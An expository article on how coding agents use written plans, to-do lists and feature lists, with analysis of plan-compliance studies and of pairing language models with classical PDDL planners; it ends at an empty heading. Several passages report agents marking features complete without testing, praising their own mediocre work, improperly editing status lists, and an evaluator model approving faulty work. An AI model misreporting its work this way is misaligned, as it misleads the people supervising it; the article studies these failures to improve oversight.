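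An *execution plan* covers both past and future. Some projects have a file called PLANS.md with rules for writing these plans, and require one for any job likely to take more than about an hour. The plan has to make sense to a newcomer who has no other documents. It describes the relevant parts of the project, specifies each edit by file and function, and gives the exact commands to run. The agent also keeps several sections up to date as it works, including a checklist with times, a list of surprises with the evidence for them, and a log of decisions with the reason for each. For the discount bug, the checklist might end like this:

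```
- [x] (10:30) Ran the £18 discount test: passed
- [ ] Submit the fix
```

The time makes this entry more useful than a checkmark alone. If the pricing file changed at 10:42, comparing that with the time in the entry shows that the test result is out of date. But this comparison happens only if the model makes it or a programmer has written a check that does.

The section for surprises comes closer to monitoring and revision than anything in a to-do list, because the agent can use it to record when something did not go as expected. The decision log can preserve the options the agent rejected, but it is weaker evidence that the agent compared them, because a model can write a convincing reason after it has already chosen.

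### Features that pass or fail

In November 2025, Justin Young of Anthropic published *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, about agents that build an application over many sessions. The agents often marked features as complete without testing them as a user would. In Young's design, a first agent expands the user's request into a list of features, and later agents implement them one at a time. According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, the list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 features with detailed test steps, all initially marked as failing.

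The shop's discount could be one entry in such a list:

```
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "A 10% discount code works on a single item",
  "steps": [
    "Put one £20 item in the basket",
    "Enter the discount code",
    "Check that the total is £18"
  ],
  "passes": true
}
```

"Validate the patch" is complete once validation has taken place, and it stays complete whatever happens later. The feature describes how the shop should behave, and its three steps explain how to check this. Like a classical planner's goal, the description can become false after an edit, and repeating the steps will then give a different result.

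However, the `passes` field records only the result from the last time the agent went through the steps. After the other programmer's edit, `"passes": true` may be as outdated as the tick next to "Validate". But with the steps written down, a later agent can repeat the check without guessing what "validate" meant. Young's design also gives it an occasion to do so, because the first agent writes a script that starts the application and runs some basic tests. If the script included the discount test and a new session ran it between the edit and the submission, a broken discount would show up.

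The feature list doesn't specify how to build a feature or which features depend on others. It is much more like the goal given to a planner than the sequence of actions the planner returns.

The coding agent sets the `passes` field itself. The notes in *Seven Mental · 心智七篇* add that it may not change anything else in an entry. That rule is probably enforced only through the prompt. ZenML reports that the model was less likely to improperly alter or delete entries when the list was in JSON, as shown above, than in Markdown, which is closer to ordinary text. The format would hardly have mattered if code had blocked such changes.

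Agents can also be too generous when they fill in the field they are allowed to change. In a follow-up post in March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic wrote that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when it is plainly mediocre. The engineer's new scaffold therefore used three agents. A planner turned a short request into a specification, a generator built the application, and an evaluator clicked through the running program and graded it. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done. One agreement contained 27 criteria for the level editor of a game-making program. A stage failed if any of the evaluator's grades fell below its minimum.

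This arrangement meets the requirement for a testable goal better than the feature list does, because the agent that builds the program no longer decides whether it works. But the evaluator is also a language model. In early runs it found real faults, then decided they were unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to rewrite the evaluator's prompt several times.

The engineer also gave the request for a game-making program to a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 in both cases. The characters responded to the controls only in the three-agent version, which cost more than 20 times as much to produce. Because each set-up was run only once and the two differed in several ways, it is impossible to tell how much the written criteria contributed.

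### Project instruction files

Files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md contain a project's standing instructions, and coding agents load them at the start of a session. OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample configuration for Codex, lists a default limit of 32,768 bytes for text from these files, or very roughly 5,000 English words. The instructions apply to every task, so they aren't a plan for fixing the discount bug. A line such as "run the tests again after any change to the pricing code" is more like an entry on an operator's delete list, because it implies that a change invalidates earlier test results, but the agent may not act on it.

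In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents act on such lines. They matched 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits, or saved sets of changes, that agents had made in 268 projects. A language model picked out 14,902 possible instructions and classified 6,552 of them as explicit, specific enough to act on, and likely to leave evidence in a commit. For 4,123 of these, the researchers obtained a small program to check whether a commit complied.

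Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply. They followed some instructions consistently and others essentially never. Part of this split comes from small numbers. More than a quarter of the instructions in the final analysis had only one relevant commit, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. The median instruction had three. If agents independently followed an instruction 60% of the time, three commits would still give one of the two extremes with probability

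$$0.6^3 + 0.4^3 = 0.28.$$

Voria and colleagues planned for this by excluding the instructions with the fewest commits and repeating their comparisons between types of instruction and between agents.

Their method reveals least about the kind of instruction needed in the bug-fixing example, because an agent that runs the tests before submitting may leave no trace of doing so in the finished files. Instructions about building and running software made up 8.8% of the explicit, specific instructions, but only 2.9% of those the researchers could potentially check. Yet such instructions are common. Voria and colleagues cite a sample of 300 projects in which 249 instruction files included commands for running tests.

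Compliance also does not show that the instruction made any difference, because an agent told to write a test with every bug fix might have done so anyway. In an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, summarised by Voria and colleagues, agents used tools named in an instruction file far more often than tools the file did not name. However, files written by developers raised the rate of solved problems only slightly, files written by language models lowered it slightly, and costs rose by about 20%.

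### Turning the tools off

Companies have started to withdraw their to-do tools. Anthropic now provides them by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. It says newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. Developers can still turn the tools on, but Anthropic advises this only if their own application reads the calls, for example to show progress to a user. It gives no measurements with this advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether the list had stopped helping the models or had begun to hinder them.

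Codex seems to have made a similar change. Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.152.0* (2026) reports that this version turned `update_plan` off by default and removed it from the default prompts. His second article, *The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In*, dates the change to 31 August 2026, one day after OpenAI updated its tests on the assumption that the tool was on. OpenAI's sample configuration does not settle whether the default changed, since its tools section lists only one built-in tool, for viewing images. Vaughan identifies the code change and the setting that restores the tool, which makes his account of the new default fairly credible. His sample calls are less reliable, because they include a status, "done", that the tool in the AGCodex copy would reject.

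Vaughan notes that many teams already track their work in programs such as Linear or Jira. With two places to record a finished step, the model did not always update both, so the lists drifted apart. When Codex runs automatically, the calls also use tokens to maintain a display that no one looks at. These reasons have little to do with better models. Removing the tool can leave outdated instructions in the prompt, such as a line in a project's AGENTS.md that tells the agent to update the plan before it marks a step as complete.

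OpenAI's first instructions presented the plan as an aid to the model, telling it to keep one "so you can follow your progress". According to a comment in the same code change, the coloured icons let users follow along. The programmer who wrote the handler was more doubtful that the plan helped the model, writing in a comment found in the AGCodex copy that the function "doesn't do anything useful" except give the model a structured way to record a plan for other programs to display. The programmer added that having to write a plan might help the model, but that the effect on performance was still to be determined. The model might also benefit from rereading the plan later, which Liu and colleagues tested by reminding agents of their plans as they worked.

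A person watching a coding agent's to-do list wants to see a few short steps and how much work remains. To handle a late edit to a file, the agent needs a record of which version passed the test and which steps depend on the result. These details would clutter the person's display, so the two purposes call for different lists. To-do tools mostly provide what the person needs, so it is not very surprising that a capable model can do without them.

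Some written plans have survived the same simplification. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer wrapped up its work early, so the context resets were no longer needed. With Opus 4.6, the engineer who built the three-agent scaffold also stopped dividing the work into one-feature stages, but kept the planner because without it the generator started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. The planner's specification described what the application should do and left most technical details open, since an early mistake in those details could have spread through later work.

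The engineer then asked for a music production program. The generator worked on it for more than two hours without the stages, and the whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. It could identify these faults because it checked the program against a written specification, whereas a to-do list with "build the recorder" marked as completed would not have revealed them.

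Even if the model doesn't need the list, it is useful to the people who supervise these agents. Without it, they can still read each tool call as it happens, but they no longer have a running list of the agent's planned next steps. They can ask the model for one or turn the tools back on, but they would then have to find out how closely the agent follows what it writes.

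## Whether written plans govern what agents do

A supervisor could compare an agent's plan with the record of what it did, but a match would not prove that the agent followed the plan. If the plan for the discount bug is to reproduce the fault before patching it, and the record contains a failing test followed by an edit, the agent might have been following the plan or might have worked in that order anyway. Many programmers do, and a model trained on their work may have picked up the habit.

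### Influence, match and enforcement

A plan *influences* an agent's actions if a different plan would have led to different actions. It *matches* them if the agent took the planned steps, for whatever reason. Program code *enforces* a plan if it reads the plan to decide which step runs next.

A plan can match an agent's actions, influence them or be enforced, and any one of these relations can hold without the others. A tide table closely matches the tides but doesn't influence them. If a 30 mph sign makes drivers do 38 instead of 50, it influences their speed without matching it. A washing machine enforces its programme, but the wash won't match the programme if somebody unplugs the machine during the rinse.

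A written plan governs what an agent does only if it influences the agent's actions, but the record of a single run can show only that the actions match the plan. To show influence, somebody has to change the plan, keep everything else the same and run the agent again to see whether its actions change.

Liu and colleagues compared the four-step bug-fixing plan in SWE-agent's standing instructions with seven alternatives, including having no plan, and analysed 21,120 runs. Most of the runs were on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that people have checked. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small model that specialises in coding. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write their own plans, and compared giving the agent its plan as advice with using code to enforce it.

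### Scoring a match

To measure how well a run matches the plan, Liu and colleagues had a program label each action with a phase. The four phases of the standard plan are navigation (finding and reading the relevant code), reproduction, patching and validation. Other actions, such as running the project's existing tests, get their own labels.

Let $\Phi$ be the set of phases in the plan and $S$ the set of phases that occur in the run. Let $L$ be the largest number of planned phases whose first occurrences come in the planned order. The compliance score PC is then the geometric mean of three parts:

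$$\mathrm{PPC} = \frac{|\Phi \cap S|}{|\Phi|}, \qquad \mathrm{POC} = \frac{L}{|\Phi|}, \qquad \mathrm{PPF} = \frac{|\Phi|}{|\Phi \cup S|},$$

$$\mathrm{PC} = (\mathrm{PPC} \cdot \mathrm{POC} \cdot \mathrm{PPF})^{1/3}.$$

PPC falls when the agent skips phases, POC falls when it does them out of order, and PPF falls when it does things the plan doesn't mention.

Liu and colleagues describe two runs in which the agent failed to fix the bug. In the first, the agent wrote a test before reading the relevant code. Navigation, reproduction, patching and validation first occurred at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. Without navigation, the remaining steps (1, 8 and 10) are in ascending order, so $L = 3$ and POC is 3/4. In the second, the agent read the code, patched it and submitted the patch without testing. It skipped two of the four phases, so PPC is 1/2. POC is also 1/2, because missing phases lower it too.

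The table gives the scores for these two runs and for two invented ones.

| Run | PPC | POC | PPF | PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases, but reproduction before navigation | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Navigation and patching only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.63 |
| All four phases in order, plus the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.93 |
| All four phases in order, then a late edit by someone else, then submission | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

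Running the existing tests is good practice, but it lowers the score. In the last row, an agent gets a perfect score even though it submits the online shop's pricing file when nobody has tested it since the other programmer's edit. An agent that ran the test again before submitting would not score higher, because the score counts only the first time each phase occurs.

These are the average scores under the standard plan:

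| Model | Bugs solved | PC when solved | PC when not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Of the four models, only Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely when they solved the bug than when they didn't, but the difference was small. Devstral-small seems to follow the plan most closely. Its compliance score is close to 0.93, the score of an agent that carries out the whole plan in order and also runs the existing tests.

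### Changing the plan

Devstral-small's actions matched the standard plan very closely, but the order of the plan's steps had almost no influence on them. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, most runs still went from navigation to reproduction, patching and validation, with some other actions in between. When they told Devstral-small to patch the code before writing a test, it still wrote the test first. Its solved runs under that plan had a POC of 0.75, exactly the score an agent gets for carrying out all four phases in the standard order.

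DeepSeek-V3 had a lower compliance score than Devstral-small, but the plan influenced it more. Without a plan, DeepSeek-V3 mostly just read the code and patched it. With the standard plan, its solved runs had an average PPC of 0.79, or just over three of the four phases. Ranking the two models by compliance would therefore wrongly suggest that the plan mattered more to Devstral-small.

The next table summarises how each change affected the number of bugs that three of the models solved, compared with the standard plan.

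| Change to the plan | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | Small drop | Small drop | Larger drop |
| No reproduction | Clear drop | Clear drop | Drop |
| No validation | Large drop | Smaller drop than without reproduction | Slight drop |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Small drop | Small drop | Larger drop |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change | Little change | Little change |
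| Patching moved before reproduction | Moderate drop | Moderate drop | From 191 bugs to 196 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Gain | Gain | Gain |

The results for DeepSeek-R1 are harder to interpret. It wrote tool calls in the wrong format in 349 runs when the plan left out reproduction, and in 413 when the plan included a summary at the end. Writing a summary has little to do with finding a bug, so these failures probably reflect the model's fragility more than the effect of plans.

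Removing the plan lowered success for all four models, and the two DeepSeek models lost the most. Liu and colleagues find this striking because these models had followed the plan less closely. That fits DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-V3 had a higher compliance score than GPT-5 mini. Without the plan, both DeepSeek models took fewer steps and often settled on a patch too soon. A plan can apparently keep a model working on the problem even if it skips some phases.

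Omitting one step from the plan did more harm overall than providing no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less often when the plan omitted reproduction than when they had no plan, as though the omission were an instruction to skip it. This is the clearest evidence that the plan influenced these two models. The influence was partial, because Devstral-small still averaged between two and three kinds of action outside its three-step plan, including reproduction.

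Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models solve more bugs. According to Liu and colleagues, the reminders kept the agents from side issues such as exploring unrelated folders. But the reminders did little to improve compliance with the plan. In solved runs, DeepSeek-V3's compliance rose only from 0.83 to 0.85, and GPT-5 mini's and Devstral-small's hardly changed. Liu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1's compliance as similar too, but in its unsolved runs it fell from 0.72 to 0.42. To-do tools may help partly in the same way, because each update puts the list back near the end of the prompt.

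Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. When Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, DeepSeek-V3 solved 177 of the 500 bugs in only some of the runs, and Devstral-small did so for 192. The five extra bugs that DeepSeek-V3 solved with the reordered plan are therefore very weak evidence that reordering helps. Among bugs with the same result in all three runs, its success rate was practically the same with either plan.

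They also repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, whose bugs are harder and less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average, and the DeepSeek models often alternated between reading and patching without reaching validation. This part of the study covers only 31 bugs. At least one model had solved each of them with the standard plan, so comparing success rates on them would favour that plan.

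A plan can also influence an agent by giving it information. In *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025), an agent first tries to fix a bug and then condenses the attempt into a short plan, which includes the reasons for the main steps and the limitations of the attempt. It then tries to fix the bug again with the plan in its prompt. This raised the success rate of several models on SWE-bench Verified. But such a plan can include facts about the bug, such as which file contains it, and those facts might help just as much if they were listed without any steps.

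### Skipping a step on purpose

Departing from a plan can be intelligent, so a low compliance score could be a sign of good judgement. If the bug report names the faulty line, for example, an agent may reasonably patch it without first writing a failing test. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini often did this on easy bugs, where the report was likely to contain everything needed to locate the fault.

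Several results support the reading that GPT-5 mini uses a plan's steps only where they help. On easy bugs, its compliance score was lower when it succeeded (0.75) than when it failed (0.81). On hard bugs the pattern was reversed, with 0.83 for successes and 0.68 for failures. It also solved clearly fewer bugs when the plan left out the reproduction step, so that step must have helped on some bugs even though the agent often skipped it.

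However, when GPT-5 mini failed on hard bugs, its PPC was only 0.62, lower than on easy bugs whether it solved them (0.72) or not (0.82), so the scores don't show that it followed the plan more closely whenever a bug was hard. Its average on hard bugs would exceed its average on easy ones only if it solved more than 43% of the hard bugs. Following the plan may have helped it solve hard bugs. But a run that is going badly may also never reach validation, in which case the low score would result from the difficulty rather than cause the failure. The hard group is also small, with about 42 bugs.

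A model might also skip reproduction because it has memorized the fix, and a record of its actions would not distinguish this from understanding the bug. Liu and colleagues looked at bugs that the models solved only without a plan. With the standard plan, the models wrote incorrect reproduction tests and then repeatedly failed to produce a patch that passed them. Without a plan, they skipped the test and wrote the correct patch straight away. GPT-5 mini solved 34 bugs in this way, though only 4 remained after bugs whose results varied between runs were excluded. Liu and colleagues call the pattern alarming because the models may have seen the fixes during training.

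PLANEX also skips steps, but only when the stored facts show that they are no longer needed, so anyone can check why it skipped them. GPT-5 mini may explain a skipped step in its thoughts, but the compliance score (PPC) doesn't take these explanations into account. PPC also weights every phase equally, so skipping either validation or reproduction lowers it by a quarter. Skipping validation is probably the more serious departure, because GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left that phase out.

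Liu and colleagues advise against maximising compliance. They suggest using it as a signal while the agent works, for example to trigger a reminder when a departure from the plan seems harmful. For the discount bug, a supervisor could ignore a missing reproduction test if the cause is obvious, but would want an alert if the agent tried to submit an untested patch.

### When the agent writes the plan

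The plan in SWE-agent comes from the scaffold's developers. An agent might follow a plan more closely if it had written the plan itself. Oota and colleagues tested how often agents carry out their own plans, using three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on SWE-bench Verified, household tasks in ALFWorld, and website tasks in Mind2Web and WebArena.

In one condition, the model chose a type of plan, wrote the plan, and then worked through the task in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in its prompt. A rule-based checker compared the plan with the agent's actions. A run passed if every step the checker could assess matched an action, in the planned order, even if the agent did other things between steps. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

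| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

These figures come from the paper's main results table, and they do not fully match the paper's text. The text gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three sets of tasks, but the table lists 12.1% for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench Verified. For WebArena, the text gives about 66% to 69%, which is higher than the table's figures for two of the three models.

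A plan counts as followed only if the agent carries out every step, so a low percentage does not mean that the agents ignored their plans. Suppose an agent carries out each step with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It will complete all $n$ steps with probability $0.8^n$, which is 33% for five steps and 21% for seven. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fully followed 36.7% of its plans with four or five steps and 21.4% of those with six or seven. An agent that carried out most of its planned steps could easily produce those results. Even so, a supervisor who expected the agent to complete a seven-step plan in full would usually be wrong.

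The checker also handles plans with alternatives poorly. One plan in the paper gives two routes for heating a tomato and throwing it away, depending on whether the tomato is in the fridge or on the countertop. The agent looked in the fridge, then went to the countertop and took the tomato from there. This was sensible, but no agent could match every step of both routes with one tomato. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote few such plans for ALFWorld, and the checker passed none of them.

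Oota and colleagues asked two people to judge 100 of the ALFWorld runs independently. The two agreed on 71% of them, compared with about 55% expected by chance given how often each said yes. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35 between the two people, and 0.31 and 0.34 between the checker and each of them. The checker is therefore about as reliable as a second human judge, but people often disagree about whether an agent has followed a plan. Nobody made the same comparison for coding or website tasks.

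### What enforcement adds

Oota and colleagues also ran each task with no plan and with an enforced plan. For enforcement, they wrote a separate program for each of four types of plan:

- A *predefined* plan is a fixed list that the agent carries out without revising it.
- A *sequential* plan runs one step at a time, and the model can rewrite the remaining steps after each result.
- A *hierarchical* plan divides the task into subgoals and smaller tasks, which the program hands to separate workers.
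- A *search* plan consists of several complete plans. The agent tries each of them from a fresh start, and a model then judges which attempt went best.

The table gives success rates in per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the last column, the program used the same type of plan for every task, and the figure is for whichever type did best.

| Tasks | No plan | Advisory plan | Enforced, type chosen by the model | Enforced, best single type |
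|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 (search) |

The advisory plan made little difference, and on two of the four sets of tasks the agent did slightly better without it. SWE-agent, by contrast, does worse without its plan, perhaps because the plan contains advice from experienced developers that a model may not produce by itself. A plan that the model has just written is less likely to add new information.

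The rise from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld overstates the effect of enforcement, because the type of plan also changed. In the advisory condition, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose a sequential plan for at least 107 of the 134 tasks. When code enforced sequential plans on all the tasks, the model solved 63.3%. On this closer comparison, enforcement adds about 15 percentage points instead of 44, and some of that may come from the extra model calls that revise the plan. With enforced predefined plans, which have no such revisions, the model solved 55.6%.

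Search also gets several attempts at each task, more than three on average. As a control, Oota and colleagues ran the agent three times without a plan and had the same judge pick the best attempt. On ALFWorld, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success from 44.0% to 52.6%, and at least one of the three attempts succeeded on 60.0% of tasks. Search still did far better, so something about trying different plans must have helped this model. For Qwen3.6-35B, the corresponding figures were 66.4% and 75.8%, against 79.6% for search, a much smaller advantage. On SWE-bench Verified, both models did slightly better with three unplanned attempts and the judge than with search. Like LATS, search works only where the agent can go back and start again.

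Different types of plan suited different tasks, but the models chose among them no better than chance. Shuffling DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices among the ALFWorld tasks would have given an expected success rate of 74.5%, slightly above the 72.1% it achieved. With perfect hindsight about which of the four types would work on each task, it would have solved 95.3% of the ALFWorld tasks and 55.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Most of this apparent gain comes from counting four attempts instead of one. When Oota and colleagues repeated the best single type three times and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the model reached 97.8% and 53.8%.

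Enforcing a plan does not ensure that the agent finishes it. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's hierarchical plans averaged 13.65 steps. The agent followed the steps in the right order but completed an average of only 2.04 within its limit of 24 actions, and it finished the whole plan in 0.5% of runs. Yet it solved the most bugs with this type of plan, so completing the plan can't explain the success. Dividing the bug into subgoals may have helped the model concentrate on the right part of the code, or the extra model calls alone may have helped.

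The quality of the written plan was also a poor guide to success. Oota and colleagues had another model rate the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's advisory plans scored 2.84 and led to success about 48% of the time, while its search plans scored lower, at 2.53, but led to success about 91% of the time. Even among plans of the same type, the correlation between a plan's rating and the result was never above 0.181. A supervisor who finds a plan convincing has learned little about whether the agent will succeed.

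### Stronger models

All seven models in the two studies are weaker than the best current ones, and it is hard to predict how stronger models would change the results. A stronger model may be better at following instructions, which would bring its actions closer to the plan. It may also work better without a plan, so that having one changes its actions less. Devstral-small solved the most bugs in the study by Liu and colleagues and still wrote its tests first, contrary to the plan. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a considerably stronger model, often abandoned its stated plans in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*.

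Neither study replaced a plan that the agent had written for itself. Liu and colleagues changed the developers' plan before the agent started, while Oota and colleagues changed only how the agent used the model's plan. To test the influence of a to-do list or a line in a ReAct trace, a researcher would have to edit it while the agent was working. In the discount example, the researcher could let the agent write "validate, then submit", swap the two steps once the patch was in place, and see which one the agent did first.

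## What a formal model adds when language models can plan unaided

Most scaffolds lack the explicit preconditions and effects that classical planners have used since STRIPS. From 2023 onwards, several research groups tried to give language models the benefit of a formal model by handing part of the work to a planner or plan checker, mainly because the language models of the time planned badly. The best language models can now solve hard planning problems without this help, so using a formal model needs a different justification.

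### The PlanBench years

If a model writes a good plan for a birthday party, it may have worked the plan out or recalled one of the many it has read. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests models on the kinds of problems used in planning competitions, starting with Blocksworld and a delivery problem called Logistics. Each prompt describes the possible actions and their restrictions in English. A program translates the model's answer back into formal actions, and a validator checks whether they reach the goal. Other tasks require the model to predict the result of a plan or to replan after an unexpected change. PlanBench also includes versions in which misleading words or random strings replace the usual names. A classical planner treats these as the same problems because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

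Early results were poor. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked on average. Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of 600 Blocksworld problems without a worked example, but none when the problems used misleading names. Kambhampati and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were roughly retrieving plans instead of making them. GPT-4 also did worse on a map-colouring type of puzzle when it criticised its own solutions, because it passed over correct answers and ended with wrong ones.

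Models that reason at length before answering narrowed the gap with classical planners. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, gave 93 competition problems to nine models released between June 2024 and February 2025. The best two, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, each solved 63.4%. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all but two of the problems.

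### Dividing the work

One response was to use the language model for translation and leave the planning to a classical planner. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a person writes the operators once for each type of problem and supplies one worked example. GPT-4 turns a new request into a PDDL problem file, which lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Fast Downward then searches for a plan, and GPT-4 translates the result back into English.

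The LLM+P paper compared GPT-4 planning alone with LLM+P, in which GPT-4 translates each problem into a file that a classical planner then solves. It tested both on 20 problems in each of seven domains. Counting any correct plan as a success, GPT-4 alone never solved more than 60% of the problems in a domain, while LLM+P solved at least 85% in five of the seven. LLM+P solved none of the Floortile problems, in which robots paint patterns on a floor, because the translations left out facts such as which tiles were next to each other. Without a worked example, GPT-4 produced no usable problem file in any domain.

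In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026), the model also writes the operators. It receives an English description of the task and the names of the actions, writes the PDDL files, and can call a syntax checker and a planner any number of times within 50 rounds. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, PDDLCoder solved 95 of 106 problems in four domains. The same model solved 79 when it reasoned step by step and wrote the plan directly.

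In LLM-Modulo, a design by Kambhampati and colleagues, the language model suggests a complete plan and a set of critics examine it. "Hard" critics check correctness, usually against a formal model. One such critic could be VAL, a standard validator for PDDL plans. "Soft" critics judge matters such as style, and may themselves be language models. A critic's feedback can be a simple rejection, a list of faults, or a suggested change, and the language model then tries again. The system returns a plan only if every hard critic accepts it. It is therefore as sound as those critics, but it finds a solution only if the language model eventually proposes one.

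With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, success rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, but only to about 10% in Blocksworld with misleading names, where the model seldom suggested anything close to a solution. With the open model Qwen3-32B, *EvoPlan* (2026), which evolves a population of candidate plans, solved 74.0% of Blocksworld problems with misleading names and 78.7% of those with random names. Language models planning directly solved no problems of either kind.

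A language model can also write part of the planner. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), a model writes 25 Python functions for each domain, each of which estimates how many steps remain to the goal. The researchers run every function on training problems and keep the best one for the planner's search. Functions written by DeepSeek-R1 solved 373 of 720 test problems, compared with 243 for a standard heuristic in the same planner. A poor function can make the search far too slow, as happened in Floortile, but it can't make the planner return an invalid plan. Having the model write the function that generates the next states, as Katz and colleagues did, is riskier because a mistake there can allow an impossible action.

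In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) went further and had models write *policies*, programs that choose the next action directly. If a policy chooses an impossible action, other code replaces it with a random possible one, so any sequence that reaches the goal is valid. For each domain, their system used either a policy or a search, whichever did better in training. It solved 630 of 900 problems, while the classical planner LAMA solved 557. In Transport, another delivery problem, some of the policies' plans had up to 100 times the plan cost of LAMA's because the policy kept undoing its own work.

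In *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, Kumar and Rana (2025) first prompt a language model to list the objects in a problem, the properties that can change, the actions with their preconditions and effects, and the constraints. They then prompt it to write a plan using only that list. They use neither a planner nor a checker.

| Design | The language model writes | Code does | A mistake by the model can cause |
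|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P | The starting state and goal | Searches for a plan | No plan, or a plan for the wrong problem |
| PDDLCoder | The operators, starting state and goal | Searches for a plan | The same |
| LLM-Modulo | Candidate plans | Checks each candidate | Another round, or no plan |
| Model-written heuristic | An estimate of the distance to the goal | Searches for a plan | A slow search |
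| Model-First Reasoning | The formal description and the plan | Nothing | A wrong description, or a plan that breaks it |

### A valid plan for the wrong problem

Suppose the owner of the online shop asks for the discount bug to be fixed, and wants the fix submitted only after it has passed its test. A language model translates the request into PDDL and writes this operator:

```
(:action submit
  :parameters (?f)
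  :precondition (and (project-open) (patched ?f) (test-written ?f))
  :effect (fix-submitted))
```

The last condition should be `(tests-pass ?f)`. As written, the operator requires a test to exist but not to pass. If the other operators are correct, the shortest plan is Locate, Reproduce, Patch, Submit, with no Validate. VAL would accept this plan because it checks the plan against the same file the planner used. The planner guarantees that its plan is valid in $M'$, the description the model wrote, but the owner needs a plan that is valid in $M$, a correct description of the task.

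The opposite mistake is less dangerous. If the model adds a requirement that nothing can satisfy, or leaves out a fact the plan needs, the planner reports that no plan exists and somebody can look into it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues say most of their failures were of this kind.

In LLM+P a person writes the operators, so the model could not make the mistake in `submit`, but it could make a similar one in the starting state. Suppose the agent stops after testing its patch, the other programmer edits the pricing file, and the agent then asks the planner what to do next. The model writes the problem file from its prompt, which still contains the line "Test passed", so it lists `(tests-pass pricing.py)` as a fact. From that input, the planner correctly returns a one-step plan, Submit. A formal planner does not correct outdated information that a language model copies into its input.

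Laule and colleagues saw missing preconditions in one of their domains, where a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs. The English description doesn't mention that a ring underneath another cannot be moved, and models often left this rule out of the operators. The planner then produced plans that pulled rings from the bottom of a stack.

To catch such errors, they added a critic, a second call to the language model that reads the English description and the plan but not the PDDL files. Of the 106 problems, 28 ended in a plan that failed in the simulated environment without the critic, and 9 did with it. Keeping the PDDL from the critic was sensible, because a checker that relies on the mistaken operators will find no fault with the plan. The critic's reliability depends on the model behind it, though. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B in every role, 31 problems ended in failed plans.

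Translating a problem into PDDL can lose knowledge that the model has. On the 30 ring problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 29 by writing the plan directly, but only 12 by translating to PDDL without the critic. It apparently followed the stacking rule when it planned in words but omitted it from the PDDL preconditions. With the critic, translation solved 28. Laule and colleagues ran each set-up only once, but a gap of 17 problems is too large to be due to chance. Translation did better on large problems, since direct planning failed on every problem with more than 100 objects.

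### Gemini against the planners

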